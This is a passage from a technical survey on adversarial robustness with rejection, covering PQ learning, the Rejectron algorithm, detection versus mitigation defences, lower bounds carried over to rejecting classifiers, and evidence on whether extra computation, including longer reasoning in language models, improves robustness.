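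A learner that sees the whole batch can detect that something is wrong when thousands of letters are nearly identical, even if each looks normal on its own. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and rejected any image it confidently placed in the test set. With a suitable threshold, the method made few errors on the batch and rejected few ordinary letters. It is the simplest form of URejectron, which did badly against small perturbations of CIFAR-10 images in the tests by Palumbo and colleagues.

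### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues named the task PQ learning after its two distributions. P is the source of the training examples and Q is the source of the test inputs, which may be anything. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q. It outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs to accept. Two quantities measure its success:

err_Q = Pr[ x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x) ], for x drawn from Q

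rej_P = Pr[ x is not in S ], for x drawn from P

A PQ learner must keep the sum of the two below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P, every Q and every target function in a given class. A learner that rejects everything fails because its rej_P is 1.

It may seem odd to count errors on the test distribution but rejections on the training distribution. In the example with 0 and 7, however, a safe learner has to reject the whole test batch, so no limit on test rejections can hold for every Q. The best available limit grows with the difference between the distributions:

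rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. The bound holds because we can produce a draw from Q by drawing an input from P and replacing it in a fraction TV(P, Q) of cases. The learner can reject the result only if it would have rejected the original draw or if that draw was replaced. For example, if the learner rejects 1% of ordinary inputs and the total variation distance is 30%, it rejects at most 31% of test inputs.

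We can learn little from that bound about which inputs the learner rejects. Under a second bound, rejected inputs that are at most Λ times as common under Q as under P make up at most Λ · rej_P of the test distribution. If Λ = 5 and the learner rejects 1% of ordinary data, this is at most 5%. Most rejections can therefore fall on inputs that are rare or absent in the training data. If those inputs come from one group of people, the system may refuse to serve that group. In such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues advise collecting more representative data instead.

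### How Rejectron chooses what to reject

Rejectron is their algorithm for PQ learning. It assumes that the target function belongs to a known class of classifiers, and works as follows.

1. Train h on the labelled examples, so that it fits all of them.
2. Among the other classifiers in the class that fit all the training examples, find the rival c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
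3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test batch, reject every input on which they disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and label the remaining inputs with h.

For example, suppose the target function answers "yes" inside one unknown interval on a line and "no" everywhere else. Suppose also that all the training examples are "no" and lie close together between 0 and 100, except for a gap from 40 to 60. Training gives an h that always answers "no". The test batch has 100 inputs, and ε is 5%.

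| Round | Where the strongest rival answers "yes" | Test inputs there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | between 40 and 60 | 30 | reject this range |
| 2 | between 20 and 21, two neighbouring training examples | 12 | reject this range |
| 3 | between 75 and 76, also neighbours | 3 | stop |

The first range is far from any training example, so there is no evidence about its labels. The second range is close to training examples on both sides, and a single test input there would not look suspicious. Twelve test inputs there might all be "yes", and h would then be wrong on all twelve. In the third range, h can be wrong on at most three inputs, which is within the permitted 5%.

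If the training data includes some "yes" examples, only two strips are uncertain. Suppose the "yes" examples run from 45 to 55 and the nearest "no" examples are at 40 and 62. If h answers "yes" from 45 to 55, the interval that fits the training data but differs most from h answers "yes" from just above 40 to just below 62. The two disagree between 40 and 45 and between 55 and 62. If more than 5% of the test batch lies in these strips, Rejectron rejects both strips. It then makes no errors, because every interval that fits the training data agrees with h on all remaining inputs.

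The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The target function fits all the training examples, so it is always a possible rival. When Rejectron stops, no rival disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the batch, so h is wrong on at most that fraction. This holds for every batch, even one chosen by an attacker who knows the training data, h and the algorithm.

The limit on rejecting ordinary inputs takes a counting argument like the one for transductive learners. Rejectron never rejects a training example. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and the rejected region depends on h and at most 1/ε rivals. If the class has VC dimension d, these can divide n training examples and n fresh ordinary inputs in at most about (2n)^(2d/ε) ways. The rest of that argument carries over, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of ordinary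 inputs that Rejectron rejects is at most

r = ( (2d/ε) · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ) ) / n

Reducing ε lowers the number of errors but allows more rounds, and with them more rejections. The two limits are roughly equal when

ε = √( 2d · log₂(2n) / n )

which is of order √(d/n) apart from the logarithm.

This is much worse than the earlier bound for small perturbations, which was of order d/n. That bound was 2.9% in the earlier example with VC dimension 20 and 10,000 training examples. Rejectron's limits in the same example are about 24% for errors and 24% for rejections of ordinary inputs. Reducing each limit to 2.9% takes about a million training examples and as many test inputs.

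### Why the slower rate is unavoidable

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better in general. For every d, there is a class of VC dimension d, with distributions P and Q, on which every learner's errors and rejections add up to at least a constant times √(d/n) on average.

A small example with d = 1 shows where the square root comes from. The learner gets 10,000 training examples. There are 100 rare inputs, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under P, and the target function outputs "yes" on exactly one of them. Under Q, every test input is one of these 100, all equally likely. On average, about 37 of the rare inputs will be missing from the training set, and there is a 37% chance that the "yes" input is among the missing ones. If it is, the learner has two options.

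- It can accept the missing inputs and answer "no". It is then wrong on one rare input in 100, or 1% of test inputs.
- It can reject all 37. It then makes no errors but rejects 0.37% of ordinary inputs.

Rejecting only some of the rare inputs gives a result in between. By contrast, 1/n is 0.01%. If the training set grows a hundredfold and there are ten times as many rare inputs, each with a probability of 1 in a million, both rates fall only by a factor of ten. Extra unlabelled test inputs don't help, because even knowing Q exactly wouldn't identify the "yes" input.

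Label noise weakens the guarantees a learner can give. Suppose the best classifier in the class is wrong on a share η of both training and test data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee that its test error rate and its rejection rate on ordinary inputs are both below √(η/8). When η is 1%, this limit is about 3.5%.

### The computing time PQ learning needs

An ordinary training routine can carry out step 2 of Rejectron without explicitly searching the whole class. The routine receives an artificial dataset with n + 1 copies of each training example, labelled by h, and one copy of each remaining test input, with the opposite of h's label. The classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset is the rival that Rejectron needs. Because of the n + 1 copies, disagreeing with h on a single training example adds more errors than disagreeing with h on all the remaining test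 inputs can remove.

Usually no classifier in the class fits such a dataset perfectly, so the routine has to find the best imperfect fit. This task, called agnostic learning, is intractable for many simple classes as far as anyone knows. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) proved that PQ learning is equivalent to an easier task called reliable learning, so an efficient method for either gives an efficient method for the other. A reliable learner must almost never answer "yes" wrongly. It may miss some true cases, but only about as many as the best classifier in the class that never answers "yes" wrongly.

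The Slice-and-Dice algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier and divides the inputs by whether that classifier labels them 0 or 1. Within each group, it trains more classifiers to pick out test inputs while almost never picking a training input, and it rejects every input they pick.

The division matters because a class may be unable to separate all the test inputs from all the training inputs at once. Suppose the class consists of straight boundaries through the centre of a plane, the training inputs are two opposite points u and −u, and the test batch also contains v and −v. Such a boundary gives opposite points opposite labels, so it can't put both v and −v on the "test" side. After the division, each part contains only one point from each pair, and a boundary can separate the test point from the training point.

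According to Kalai and Kanade, PQ learning is probably easier than agnostic learning but harder than standard learning without noise. Parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd, are PQ-learnable, but nobody knows how to learn them efficiently from noisy labels, and several cryptographic systems rely on that difficulty. Conjunctions, which answer "yes" only if every condition on a list holds, are easy to learn in the standard setting. But an efficient PQ learner for them would solve the long-standing open problem of learning DNF formulas, which answer "yes" if at least one of several conjunctions holds.

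Later work avoids these obstacles by assuming that the training inputs follow a known, convenient distribution, while the test inputs may still be anything. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, gave the first PQ learners whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of input features. With m features, Gaussian training inputs and no label noise, the running time is m^O(log 1/ε) for halfspaces, which label inputs by which side of a flat boundary they lie on. The method looks for a polynomial whose average square is far larger on the test batch than on the training data. Nearly all the inputs where that polynomial takes extreme values are unlike the training data, so the method removes them and repeats the search.

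That method was still slow for DNF formulas. With s terms and uniformly random bits as training inputs, the exponent of m grew roughly as √s. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) reduced the exponent to the order of log² s, which nearly matches standard learning. Its filter compares test and training data separately on the inputs that the learned classifier labels "yes" and those it labels "no", much as Slice-and-Dice does. The filter also gives polynomial running times for several other classes. Photographs do not follow any of the distributions these proofs assume, so the results do not yet provide a guarantee for image classifiers.

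Comparing a classifier with its rivals also works for decisions made in sequence. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, apply this idea to a program that imitates an expert in a changed environment, such as a driving system in a new city. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, stops the program at the first step where any of a small set of rival policies would act differently. The number of rivals it needs depends on the permitted error, not on the length of the task.

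### Detection and mitigation

Rejectron's guarantee holds against attackers with unlimited computing power. In their 2025 paper, Gluch and Goldwasser limit the computing time and number of examples available to both the attacker and the defender, and ask whether it's easier to detect a bad batch or to answer it correctly. The two sides act in this order.

1. The defender trains a model f and publishes it, but may keep some secret information.
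2. The attacker studies f and submits a batch of inputs.
3. The defender responds. In defence by detection, the response is a single bit that either flags the batch as suspicious or lets it pass. In defence by mitigation, it is the same bit together with a new set of answers.

In both kinds of defence, f must be wrong on at most a share ε of natural inputs, and the defender must rarely (with a probability of at most about δ) flag a natural batch. A detector must also ensure that f is rarely wrong on more than a share ε of a batch that passes. For a mitigator, the same limit applies to the new answers. A PQ learner fits this scheme if the defender flags every batch in which the learner rejects more than a set share of the inputs.

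For classification, the two defences are equivalent. A detector becomes a mitigator if it returns f's answers along with its flag. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender runs it on the batch and compares its answers with f's. The defender flags the batch if the mitigator does, or if the answers differ on more than a 4ε fraction of the inputs.

Take an error rate of ε = 1% and batches of 1,000 inputs. The threshold is then 40 disagreements.

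- On a natural batch, each set of answers is wrong on about 10 inputs or fewer, and the proof allows for 20. Two correct answers to a classification question are the same, so a disagreement means that at least one answer is wrong. There are at most 20 + 20 = 40 disagreements, and the batch passes.
- Suppose the attacker finds a batch on which f is wrong more than 70 times. If it passes, the answers differ on at most 40 inputs, so the new answers repeat f's mistake on more than 30. That is more than 3% of the batch, and the mitigator makes so many errors without raising a flag only with a probability of about δ.

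The detector therefore lets f be wrong on up to 7% of a batch, where the mitigator allowed 1%. The published proof uses 7%, but 5% is enough, since 50 − 40 leaves 10 mistakes, the most a mitigator may make. The chance of flagging a natural batch also rises, to at most about 8δ. The conversion is fast because it needs only one run of the mitigator and one of f on each input.

This is still not an efficient version of Tramèr's conversion, because a mitigator may flag a batch instead of answering it correctly. In the example with 0 and 7, a mitigator has no more evidence about the label of 7 than a detector has, and both must flag it.

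### When many answers are correct

For models that generate text or images, only the conversion from mitigation to detection fails, because it relies on comparing answers. Two correct summaries of the same article will almost always differ, so the defender would flag nearly every natural batch. The second half of the proof still works, because if f is wrong and the new answer is identical, the new answer is wrong too.

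Gluch and Goldwasser show that no other conversion can replace this one, assuming certain cryptographic tools exist. They construct a generative task that a defender can handle by mitigation but not by detection.

Every input in the task has a level. A correct answer to an input of level k is another input, of level at least k + √k. To produce an input of level k, a party must prove that it holds k different digital signatures. New signatures come only from natural examples, so the level measures how many examples were used to produce the input. A natural input has level k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so high levels are extremely rare in nature. Half of the natural inputs are encrypted in a way that hides their level but still allows computation on them.

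Suppose the defender trains f on K = 10,000 examples. An attacker can give f an input of level 1 and then repeatedly feed f's answer back to it. Each answer is a harder question than the last, and after about 200 rounds the level is near 10,000, where f runs out of signatures and fails. The attacker encrypts the question that f could not answer and submits the result. This looks exactly like a natural encrypted input, so a detector can't flag it without flagging natural inputs too. The attacker needs only a constant number of examples, and extra examples do not help the detector.

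A mitigator can answer the question. After the input arrives, it collects on the order of √K fresh examples (a few hundred here) and combines their signatures with those from training. This is enough because the attacker, who has far fewer than K examples, can't get anything from f much above level 10,100.

A defender might publish an f that does better on encrypted inputs than on plain ones, and the attacker could not tell. Gluch and Goldwasser therefore use a form of encryption that lets the attacker check whether f's answer to an encrypted question is correct. The task exists only to prove the separation, and whether any practical generative task behaves the same way is an open question.

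### The 2026 revision

An October 2026 revision of Gluch and Goldwasser's paper changes the comparison to distinguish a defender that commits to its model and flagging rule before the attack (an "adversarial defence") from one that may also compute new answers afterwards (an "active" defence). It adds a third possibility, the transferable attack, which produces inputs that every defender of limited size tends to answer wrongly and cannot distinguish from natural ones.

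Public-key encryption gives a classification task with such an attack. Each input consists of a public key, a visible bit and an encrypted bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. The two bits are equal in natural inputs, so a classifier that reads the visible bit is always right on them. The attacker encrypts one random bit and shows another. Any efficient defender is then wrong about half the time, and it can't recognize the mismatched inputs without breaking the encryption. With unlimited computing time, Rejectron would stop this attack by finding the correct decryption rule and using it as the rival, since that rule fits all the training examples and disagrees with the visible bit on half of the attacked batch.

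Other classification tasks have a simple defence. Suppose the correct label is "yes" for all numbers above an unknown threshold. The defender can flag any input that could have either label given the training examples. No attacker can then cause an unflagged error, and few natural inputs are flagged, because few lie between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". For intervals, when all the training examples are "no", the same rule would flag almost every new input, because a tiny "yes" interval could surround it. Rejectron needs the test batch to determine which of these possible intervals to guard against.

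The revision proves that every classification task that a small enough learner can learn has either a transferable attack or an adversarial defence. The proof sets up a game between all attackers and all defenders up to a certain size. If the attackers have the better mixed strategy, a random choice among a modest number of them is a transferable attack. Otherwise, a random choice among defenders gives the defence. To decide what to flag, the defence tosses a secret coin to choose between those defenders' flags and the older test of whether their answers disagree with the published model.

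The side that wins may need roughly the square of its opponent's computing resources, and the guarantees are loose. With an error rate of 1%, the transferable attack makes every smaller defender wrong at least 10% of the time while changing its flagging rate by less than one percentage point from the rate on natural inputs. The defence guarantees only that, against each smaller attacker, either the model is wrong less than 25% of the time or its flagging rate differs from normal by at least 0.005 percentage points. A difference that small would not help in judging a single input.

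For classification, an active defence can still be converted into an adversarial defence about as large as its two phases combined, so the 2025 equivalence still holds in a new form. The revision states that Tramèr's reduction does not apply in this setting, where the attacker can move an input any distance.

For generation, the separation remains, and the revision adds a second task in which levels measure steps of computation instead of examples. The defender must extend a long calculation that no known method of parallel computation can speed up much. A model fixed in advance fails once the attacker reaches a point beyond its training, while an active defender can continue from that point for relatively few steps. The dichotomy fails on this task because neither an adversarial defence nor a transferable attack exists. There is no defence because an attacker can always find a question that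 the fixed model cannot answer, and no transferable attack because a defender that computes after the question arrives answers most questions correctly.

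## Which limits carry over to classifiers that reject

Researchers have proved several limits on how robust ordinary classifiers can be. Many of them also apply to rejecting classifiers, at twice the radius. The rule follows from the first conversion:

If every ordinary classifier, however slow, has a robust error of at least β at radius ε, then every rejecting classifier has a robust error with rejection of at least β at radius 2ε.

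The proof is by contradiction. If a rejecting classifier had an error below β at 2ε, the conversion would turn it into an ordinary classifier with an error below β at ε, and no such classifier exists.

Tramèr's paper gives the radius for rejecting classifiers as ε/2, but it should be 2ε. Converting a rejecting classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives an ordinary classifier that is robust only at ε/4, which a limit on ordinary classifiers at ε does not rule out. The line with clean inputs at 0 and 10 is a counterexample to the printed version. If the two inputs are equally likely, every ordinary classifier has a robust error of at least 50% at a radius of 5. With ε/2, the same limit would apply to rejecting classifiers at 2.5, but one that accepts only 0 and 10 makes no errors at any radius below 10. At the corrected radius of 10, an attacker can turn either clean input into the other, so the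 limit holds.

For distances such as L∞ and L2, the second conversion gives the same relation in reverse. The lowest possible robust error without rejection at ε therefore equals the lowest possible robust error with rejection at 2ε. The first conversion preserves clean accuracy and the number of training examples, so limits that involve either of these carry over too.

### Clean accuracy against robustness

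Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label is +1 or −1, with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

- The first feature equals the label with probability p, for example 95%, and has the opposite sign otherwise.
- Each of the other d features is the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

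Each of these d weak features is a poor predictor of the label on its own, but if η is 3/√d, the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, and an attacker who shifts each of them by 2η, or 0.06, can make them look exactly like those of the opposite class. The same shift barely affects the first feature, which is always 1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

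p · δ / (1 − p)

at an L∞ radius of 2η. When p is 95%, this is 19δ. A classifier that labels 99% of clean inputs correctly therefore withstands attacks on at most 19% of them, and one with a clean accuracy of 96% on at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature scores 95% on both.

By the rule, a rejecting classifier that answers 99% of clean inputs correctly has a robust accuracy with rejection of at most 19% at 4η. (The printed radius would be η, where the limit is false even without rejection. A classifier can trust the first feature unless the average of the others contradicts it by more than η/2. It then labels 99.7% of clean inputs correctly and withstands attacks on about 89%.)

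In this task, the limit for rejecting classifiers already holds at 2η, so the option to reject gains nothing. After the attack, 95% of inputs look like clean inputs of the opposite class whose first feature is wrong. Such inputs make up 5% of clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can reject or mislabel at most a fifth of them, so it accepts and mislabels at least four fifths of the attacked inputs that resemble them, which is 76% of all inputs. In the classifier's best case, the attack also succeeds on the 5% of inputs whose first feature was wrong from the start, so it fails on only 19%. Rejection can therefore gain at most the factor of two in the rule, and in some tasks it gains nothing.

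### The number of training examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions, centred on opposite points θ and −θ. The coordinates of θ are typically about 1 in size, while the noise in each coordinate can be of order d^(1/4), or about 10 when d is 10,000. A single training example is still enough to get an error of at most 1% on unperturbed inputs. The learner uses that example as an estimate of θ, reversing its sign if it came from the class centred on −θ, and labels each new input by whether it points more towards that estimate or its opposite. The estimate is poor in each coordinate, but the classifier combines the weak evidence from all 10,000.

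Robustness takes more examples. For an L∞ radius ε, above a small minimum and up to ¼, averaging about ε²√d examples (times a constant) gives a robust error of at most 1%. With fewer than a constant times

ε²√d / log d

examples, every learning method has an expected robust error of almost 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The limit holds for methods with unlimited computing time.

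For a rejecting classifier that must be robust at radius ε, the rule replaces ε with ε/2 in this formula. Rejection therefore lowers the required number of examples to a quarter of the original limit at best. The dependence on d does not change, so four times as many features still require twice as many examples, apart from the logarithm.

The rule applies only to limits that cover every ordinary classifier. In a second task by Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers, which label inputs by a weighted sum of their features, again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs no more examples than it would without an attacker. The limit for linear classifiers doesn't imply one for rejecting classifiers, because the converted classifier searches around its input and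 is generally not linear.

### Distances between real images

Distances between images can set limits on robustness for real data. If two images from different classes are at most 2ε apart, no ordinary classifier is robust on both at radius ε, because it must give the image halfway between them a single label. No rejecting classifier is robust on both at radius 2ε, because each image is within that radius of the other, and if the classifier accepts both with their correct labels, each is an adversarial example for the other.

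Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used this to calculate the lowest possible robust error for two classes. They paired as many images as possible with an image of the other class within 2ε, using each image only once. Any classifier makes at least one error per pair, and they proved that the best classifier makes exactly one per pair and no others. For example, if 2,000 images of each class yield 400 pairs, the lowest possible robust error is 400 out of 4,000, or 10%.

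On two classes from each of three image collections, networks trained on attacked images did worse than the limit given by the method, and the gap grew with the radius. For L∞ distance, the classes were so far apart that the limits were of little interest.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to more than two classes. The best deterministic ordinary classifier is right on the largest set of images in which those with different labels are more than 2ε apart. A rejecting classifier that accepts only this set is right on all of it at radius 2ε, and no other rejecting classifier can be right on more images. Finding the largest set is NP-hard with three or more classes, so Dai and colleagues calculated upper and lower bounds on the error instead.

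| Dataset | Euclidean radius | Lowest possible robust error on the training images | Certified robust error of the best network listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.52 | 0% | 27% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.0 | 0% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0% | 80% |

The last row shows how little such limits constrain detectors. Under the rule, a rejecting classifier could classify every CIFAR-10 training image correctly and withstand every attack at a Euclidean radius of 4.0. The limit therefore does not rule out the claim by Raghuram and colleagues at that radius, though the claim is far above the baseline. For handwritten digits, however, distances between images were enough to refute their claim.

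The zeros also don't show that anyone could learn such a classifier. It could memorize the training images, and new images may lie closer to training images from other classes.

### Limits that depend on computing time

Some results show that robust classifiers exist for a task but that no fast method can find one. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) gave the first example in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*. They hide the difference between two classes in a few randomly chosen directions of a high-dimensional space and make the data look much like ordinary noise. A simple linear classifier can still label clean inputs correctly, and a slow method can learn a robust classifier from a moderate number of examples. But a large family of methods, including standard neural network training, learns only from averages over the data. The paper proves that these methods would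 need exponentially many averages to learn a robust classifier, even if each average were extremely precise.

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, extended the result to all fast methods, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Their task has a classifier that withstands changes about as large as the inputs. According to *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019), robust classifiers for this task can also run fast, so the only difficulty is finding one.

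These limits do not carry over. If a fast method found a robust rejecting classifier for one of these tasks, the conversion would produce an ordinary classifier that needs a very long search to label an input. Such a slow classifier would not contradict a proof that fast methods fail, so a task may have a fast, robust rejecting classifier even if it has no ordinary one that is both fast and robust.

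A likely example comes from error-correcting codes. Suppose the clean inputs are strings of bits that pass a long list of parity checks, each of which requires a group of bits to contain an even number of ones. The label depends on whether another group has an even or odd number of ones. If the groups are chosen at random, any two strings that pass every check usually differ in many places.

A learner can use ordinary algebra to work out the checks and the labelling rule from a moderate number of examples. If it then rejects every string that fails a check, it is robust with rejection at any radius below D, the smallest distance between valid strings. An ordinary classifier robust up to D/2 would have to label strings that contain errors. Anyone who could build such classifiers for enough different labelling rules could use the labels to reconstruct the original string. Nobody knows a fast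 way to correct that many errors in a random code of this kind, and some encryption systems rely on that difficulty. A fast version of Tramèr's conversion that worked for every classifier would break those systems.

The attacker's computing time matters too. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses digital signatures, short codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. Each clean input contains some data, a signature for the data and the public key. The classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match. An attacker who alters the data has to forge a new signature, which no fast method can do. The attacker also cannot substitute their own key, because the input stores the public key in an error-correcting code, and replacing it would take too many changes.

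With unlimited time, however, an attacker could forge the signature. Signatures are short, so a forgery changes only a few bits. Many clean inputs therefore have wrongly accepted points nearby, though no practical attack can find them. Robust error with rejection counts these points, so it can be high even though the classifier is safe in practice. Tramèr's conversion would fail here however long it ran, because its exhaustive search could find a forged input and copy the wrong label. A detector like this could accurately report strong results against every known attack, but those results would not imply that a robust ordinary classifier exists, even a slow one.

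No detector in Tramèr's survey is claimed to offer this kind of protection, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether such protection could work for practical tasks such as image classification. They also built a task in which signatures protect a classifier that never rejects, so the approach doesn't always need the option to reject.

### Patches

The rule requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the size of an adversarial patch does not. For patches, rejection can increase the size that a classifier withstands by far more than a factor of two. Suppose two clean images of 32 × 32 pixels have different labels and differ only in the top-left and bottom-right pixels. A patch of 31 × 31 pixels cannot cover both corners, so a classifier that labels these two images correctly and rejects everything else withstands any one patch of that size. But changing the top-left pixel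 of the first image to match the second produces the same picture as changing the bottom-right pixel of the second to match the first. A classifier that cannot reject must give this picture a single label, so it fails on at least one of the two images against a one-pixel patch.

A limit on ordinary classifiers carries over to classifiers that reject if we measure an attack's strength by the number of patches rather than their size. If no ordinary classifier achieves a given robust error against one patch, no rejecting classifier achieves it against two patches of the same size.

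Defences against patches can come with either of two guarantees. Certified recovery means that the label stays correct whatever patch the attacker adds. Certified detection means that the classifier either gives the correct label or rejects the image. In masking, a common approach to patch defence, the defender chooses a set of masks that each blank out part of the image, so that every possible patch is completely covered by at least one mask.

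- For detection, the defender runs the network once with each mask, accepts the image if all the labels agree, and otherwise rejects it. Suppose the network labels the clean image correctly under every mask. After an attack, the mask that covers the patch still gives the correct label, so the labels can agree only on the correct one.
- For recovery, the defender looks for a first mask under which the label stays the same whichever second mask is added, and outputs that label. Suppose the network labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If the first mask covers the patch, every second mask gives the correct label. If it does not, one of the second masks does, so the labels can again agree only on the correct one.

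Recovery from one patch requires correct labels under every pair of masks, while detection of one patch requires them only under each mask alone. The two-mask condition would also be enough to detect two patches, so the factor of two reappears in the number of patches. Recovery takes a modest amount of computation here because the masks limit where the defender has to search. With 36 masks, detection takes 36 runs of the network and recovery takes at most 666.

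### Whether computation can buy robustness

Tramèr's plausibility check assumes that a long search does not by itself make a classifier much more robust. The two conversions add no robustness. The second turns an ordinary classifier that is robust at 4/255 into a rejecting one that is robust at 8/255, and the first turns that back into an ordinary classifier that is robust at 4/255. So if a detector really does beat the baseline by 45 points, it must have learned something in training that ordinary classifiers have not, and that only a slow search can turn into labels. This would happen in the task with parity checks, but whether it can happen with photographs is an open question.

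Bubeck and colleagues list four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right method. The check is most reliable if the obstacle is data and least reliable if it is computation. Bubeck and colleagues argue against the data explanation. If a known finite family contains a robust classifier, a learner can find one by testing every member, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the family's size. This search happens during training, to choose a classifier, whereas Tramèr's search starts after training.

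Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that withstood attacks on all of CIFAR-10's training images but only 47% of its test images. This suggests that a lack of training data limited the network's robustness, though more computation during training might have found a network that did equally well on the training images and better on new ones.

More direct evidence comes from defences that do extra computation on each input. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine of them. Seven try to "purify" the input by changing it into one the network is more likely to label correctly, and these are the practical defences most similar to Tramèr's search. The other two adjust the network's internal values. The table shows six of the nine, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

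| Defence | Time per image, compared with the network alone | Reported robust accuracy | After re-testing | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 2 times | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 8 times | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 40 times | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Yoon and colleagues | 176 times | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Mao and colleagues | 407 times | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
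| Shi and colleagues | 518 times | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

All nine defences did worse than their designers had reported. Four made an already robust network less robust, and one made no difference. The other four improved networks that had little or no robustness, but none of those networks became nearly as robust as the best ordinary networks.

One of the original tests shows how such figures become inflated. Kang and colleagues tested their defence partly on images that AutoAttack had made to attack the underlying network. But AutoAttack returns the clean image when it finds no successful attack, so most of these images were unaltered. On 1,000 test images, the defence scored 60.9% against AutoAttack's output and 52.2% against images altered to maximise the underlying network's loss.

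These results make it less likely that a short search can produce large gains. They don't rule out such gains from an exhaustive search, because the defences that follow gradients take at most 40 steps and none has a robust detector to check whether the search has reached a reliable image. Extra computation on each input can also help. The defence by Yoon and colleagues raised an undefended network's robust accuracy from zero to 33.7%, using a separately trained model of what images look like. But an ordinary network trained on attacked images does much better in a single run.

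The best evidence that computation helps comes from language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer while under attack. They had not trained the models to resist these attacks. More reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero. Exceptions included attacks that exploited ambiguous rules or led the model to reason less.

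Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains from longer reasoning in smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when the attacker had access to the reasoning steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), the revised paper discussed in the previous section, proves for a constructed generative task that gains of this kind are also possible in theory. The extra computation is only about the square root of the computation the defender uses for training, but it goes into a separate calculation rather than into running the published model for longer.

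The results on reasoning are only indirect evidence about Tramèr's search. A reasoning model can compare a request with written rules for its behavior, while the search looks for a nearby image that a detector accepts. Attacks on text also rarely have a fixed radius for the conversion to halve.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. It tests this on models that take both images and text. If this also holds for searches around an image, a search would help least where ordinary classifiers are weakest, which counts against the claims that the plausibility check flags. Raghuram and colleagues' claim on CIFAR-10 would require a search to raise robust accuracy from 10% to 56%.
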